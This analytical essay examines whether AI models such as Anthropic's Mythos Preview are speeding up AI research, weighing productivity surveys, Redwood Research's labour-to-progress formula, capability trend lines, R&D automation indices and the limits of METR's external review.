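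Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. Anthropic takes the figure seriously but estimates that a productivity gain of this size speeds up overall progress by less than 2×, mainly because researchers also need compute to test promising ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the reported gain.

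"Productivity" could mean several things here. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on meetings, reading and planning. Claude now makes her four times as fast at coding and no faster at anything else:

- She is 4 times as fast at coding.
- Her old week's work now takes 25 hours instead of 40, so she is 1.6 times as fast at that.
- If she still codes for 20 hours, her new week's work would have taken 100 hours without AI, which is 2.5 times as long.

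The last figure overstates her gain if she fills the extra time with dashboards and small fixes she wouldn't have thought worth doing before. All three figures are reasonable answers to a survey question about productivity, and Anthropic hasn't published the question it asked.

Redwood Research prefers a stricter definition of the speedup, which is how much faster all employees would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to be equally happy without AI assistance. Its low-confidence guess for Anthropic was about 1.55×, or about 1.75× for research engineering alone. It considered a 4× speedup by this definition very unlikely, but if that were the true figure, it would shorten its expected time until AI fully matches human researchers from about five years to 2.5.

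To convert a labour speed-up into a speed-up of overall progress, Redwood Research assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. With the amount of compute for experiments held fixed, the formula is

$$\text{overall pace}=\tfrac{2}{3}\,S^{a}+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

$S$ is how many times faster the staff work, and $a$ measures how much research depends on labour as opposed to experiments. At $a=0.55$, the preferred value, making staff four times as fast speeds up algorithmic progress by about 2.15× and overall progress by about 1.75×. Redwood Research finds values between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice matters a great deal:

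| Value of $a$ | Overall pace if staff are 4× as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3× | 40× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.75× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

The top row shows the value at which Anthropic's claim would hold in this formula, since ten times 4× is 40×. That value is slightly below the lowest that Redwood Research considers plausible. As Redwood Research understands it, the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8×. Anthropic may have its own model of how labour turns into progress, and Redwood Research wants it to publish that model or let a third party review it.

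Even if the 4× labour speed-up is literally true, the central estimate supports Anthropic's conclusion that the overall effect is below 2×. But the margin is small, whereas Anthropic describes a very wide one. If the true labour speed-up is closer to 1.55×, the formula gives an overall pace only about 18% faster, which is well below 2×. The result therefore depends more on what the survey question means than on the details of the formula.

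Surveys may not be able to settle the matter. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people are probably no better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them.

Code output is also an imperfect measure of how much AI speeds up development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged per day was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The amount merged per engineer has grown about eightfold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly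 overstates the productivity gain.

### AI help could keep the line straight

The weakest step in Anthropic's argument is the inference from a steady line to the absence of a large AI contribution. The measured pace is the pace that people would have achieved alone, multiplied by whatever AI adds:

$$\text{measured pace}=\text{pace without AI}\times\text{AI multiplier}$$

Suppose the index keeps rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year. That line doesn't show how much AI has contributed, because the contribution depends on how fast people would have progressed alone. If they would still have managed 14 points a year, AI has added nothing. If they would have managed 10, AI has raised the pace by 40%, and if they would have managed 7, AI has doubled it.

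The last case is plausible. Chip density grew steadily for decades only because the industry increased its number of researchers 18-fold. Anthropic's August Risk Report says that AI use was "a key factor in maintaining the current rate" of progress. If that is right, the company's steady trend is partly the result of AI help, so it can't serve as an AI-free baseline for measuring that help.

Mowshowitz finds the graph hard to reconcile with what he sees. He notes that Anthropic believes AI is accelerating its progress, though by less than a factor of two, and wonders whether the growing difficulty of progress is offsetting this speedup. He calls this explanation "a stretch". It does require the two effects to roughly cancel, but the error bars on the index would hide a mismatch of several points a year.

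The comparison is even harder because Anthropic's headcount and compute have been growing several-fold a year, which may have been enough to offset the rising difficulty of improving models without any help from AI. Nobody can observe what the pace would have been without AI, because no leading company is going to stop using it for six months to find out. A company could withhold its newest model from randomly chosen teams for a while and compare their results with those of other teams, but this would miss benefits that take a long time to appear.

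The April card says that Anthropic cares about the model's own contribution to the pace of development, while the August wording compares progress with "pre-AI-acceleration rates". If AI doubles a pace that would otherwise have halved, it has crossed the threshold on this reading of the April card, but not under the August wording. The August version is defensible because the world doesn't have to adapt any faster as long as the total pace is unchanged. But it would let a company become heavily dependent on AI to do its research without triggering the warning, and the trend line could then steepen quickly if AI's contribution grew faster than the difficulty of making further progress.

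It is also unclear which years count as before the acceleration. If AI had already raised the pace by 30% while Anthropic was establishing its trend of 14 points a year, the earlier rate was about 10.8 points a year, and doubling it gives 21.5. A slope ratio of only 1.54 would then cross the threshold, and that is barely distinguishable from normal variation in Anthropic's index.

Even a real bend in the trend would show up late because, as the August report acknowledges, its indicators lag. A model that benefited from Mythos Preview at every stage, from early ablations to post-training, might not appear until many months after staff began using Mythos Preview. By the time the improvement shows up in the index, researchers could already be using an even stronger system.

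The index may also understate the research value of the models that matter most here, those trained mainly to do research. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, or roughly one month of progress, yet it did much better on CoBench. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give it a broad set of general skills because it was meant for internal work. The public ECI wouldn't include such a model.

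METR raised a related objection to Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covered the weaker Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, so the risk was low. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically before fully automating research. For example, it might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the direction.

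The later card for Mythos Preview considers this possibility but calls it unlikely by default. Anthropic already devotes a lot of talent and compute to improving its models, so it thinks a dramatic acceleration would require either very broad abilities or extreme ones in a few core areas, which it expects staff would notice. This is plausible for a sudden change but less convincing for a gradual one, because people get used to new tools and staff would have to notice their work getting a little easier each month.

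### More direct measures

Since the index responds slowly and can't identify causes, companies have begun to measure AI's share of the research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August.

This measure changes much sooner than a capability index does, but it doesn't directly measure speed-up. If people spent no time on the 26% of the work that Claude leads and worked as before on the rest, the same research would take 74% of the time, making them 1.35 times as fast. Under Redwood Research's formula, overall progress would then be about 12% faster. To double the pace of overall progress this way, Claude would have to lead about 81% of the work. These figures leave out Claude's help with work that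 people still lead, and they assume that people would otherwise have done all of Claude's work.

Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and their ratings may be wrong about how much a person contributed in conversation or by choosing the problem. There would still be a sharp rise even if this error were fairly large, but the exact level might be wrong.

OpenAI reported a milestone instead of an index. In *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, the agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI aims to build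 an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

That intervention rate is worth tracking over time because supervision limits how many agents one person can use. Ten agents that each need an hour of attention a day would take up a researcher's whole day, but the same researcher could supervise dozens if each needed only ten minutes. A modest gain in reliability might therefore speed up research more than a large gain in the difficulty of the tasks agents can complete.

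Controlled research tasks give a third kind of evidence. An outside tester gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution rested on five key insights. Anthropic reports that the model rediscovered four of them, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The tester estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four.

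The model missed the fifth, partly because it ran short of time and partly because it judged its own ideas badly and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem also suited AI unusually well because it had a clear measure of success and gave quick feedback. The result shows that a model can do some real research, but not how much it would speed up a laboratory with thousands of messier problems.

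Anthropic's statements on whether AI is speeding up its own development vary in tone. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Earlier that month, the system card for Mythos 5.1 said that the model's ability to accelerate internal research was "in line with current trends" and that the model remained well below the company's human researchers. The August report falls between the two. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says the report found signs of acceleration. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

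These statements are compatible if the feedback is real but weak. AI that helps build better AI is recursive self-improvement in a literal sense, even if each round adds less than the last. But someone who read only Amodei's essay would probably expect the trend to be steepening, whereas Anthropic judged in September that its index had returned to the old slope after one jump. The essay argues for coordinated limits on the pace of development, while the card has to justify releasing a model, so each may emphasize the evidence that suits its purpose.

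### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether released models are improving faster, because Epoch AI's index and many of the scores behind it are public. They can't check most of the evidence about causes, including what the advance behind Mythos Preview was, the interviews about it, the wording of the productivity survey and Anthropic's estimate of how labour turns into progress.

METR has had more access than anyone else outside Anthropic. For METR's review of the February report, Anthropic provided an unpublished supplement. It included some results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, the survey questions, and an internal review. METR found the public summaries generally consistent with this material but couldn't test whether the material was complete.

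The terms of that review also limited METR's independence. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its text to Anthropic before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the process was a pilot, could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the published review included METR's conclusion that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

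METR published two versions, one based on the report as first written and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It recommends the original. Having both lets readers see which problems Anthropic fixed only after an outsider pointed them out, such as the claim about the survey respondent who had never answered the key question.

Outside review is also not yet routine. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some authority over the company, could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report but had not. Amodei's September essay commits Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, which could help a lot if they are allowed to see unreleased models and report their findings freely.

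Several disclosures that take little effort would make the existing claims easier to test. Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish the survey question, how long people spent on it, and its leaders' estimate of the labour speed-up, using a precise definition. It would prefer a third party to run such surveys in the same way at every AI company. It would rather hear from staff who have thought carefully about the definitions than from a representative sample.

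METR recommends tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs over time, which should give earlier signs than a capability index. Efficiency data could distinguish progress due to better methods from progress due to larger training runs. Spending data would show whether a steady trend had required ever more staff and compute, or whether those inputs had levelled off while AI took over more of the work. If a company published both sets of data each quarter, along with the share of work that AI leads, outsiders could at least estimate how fast progress would be without AI. A company with reasonable concerns about helping its competitors could instead give the figures to an evaluator who publishes only the estimate.
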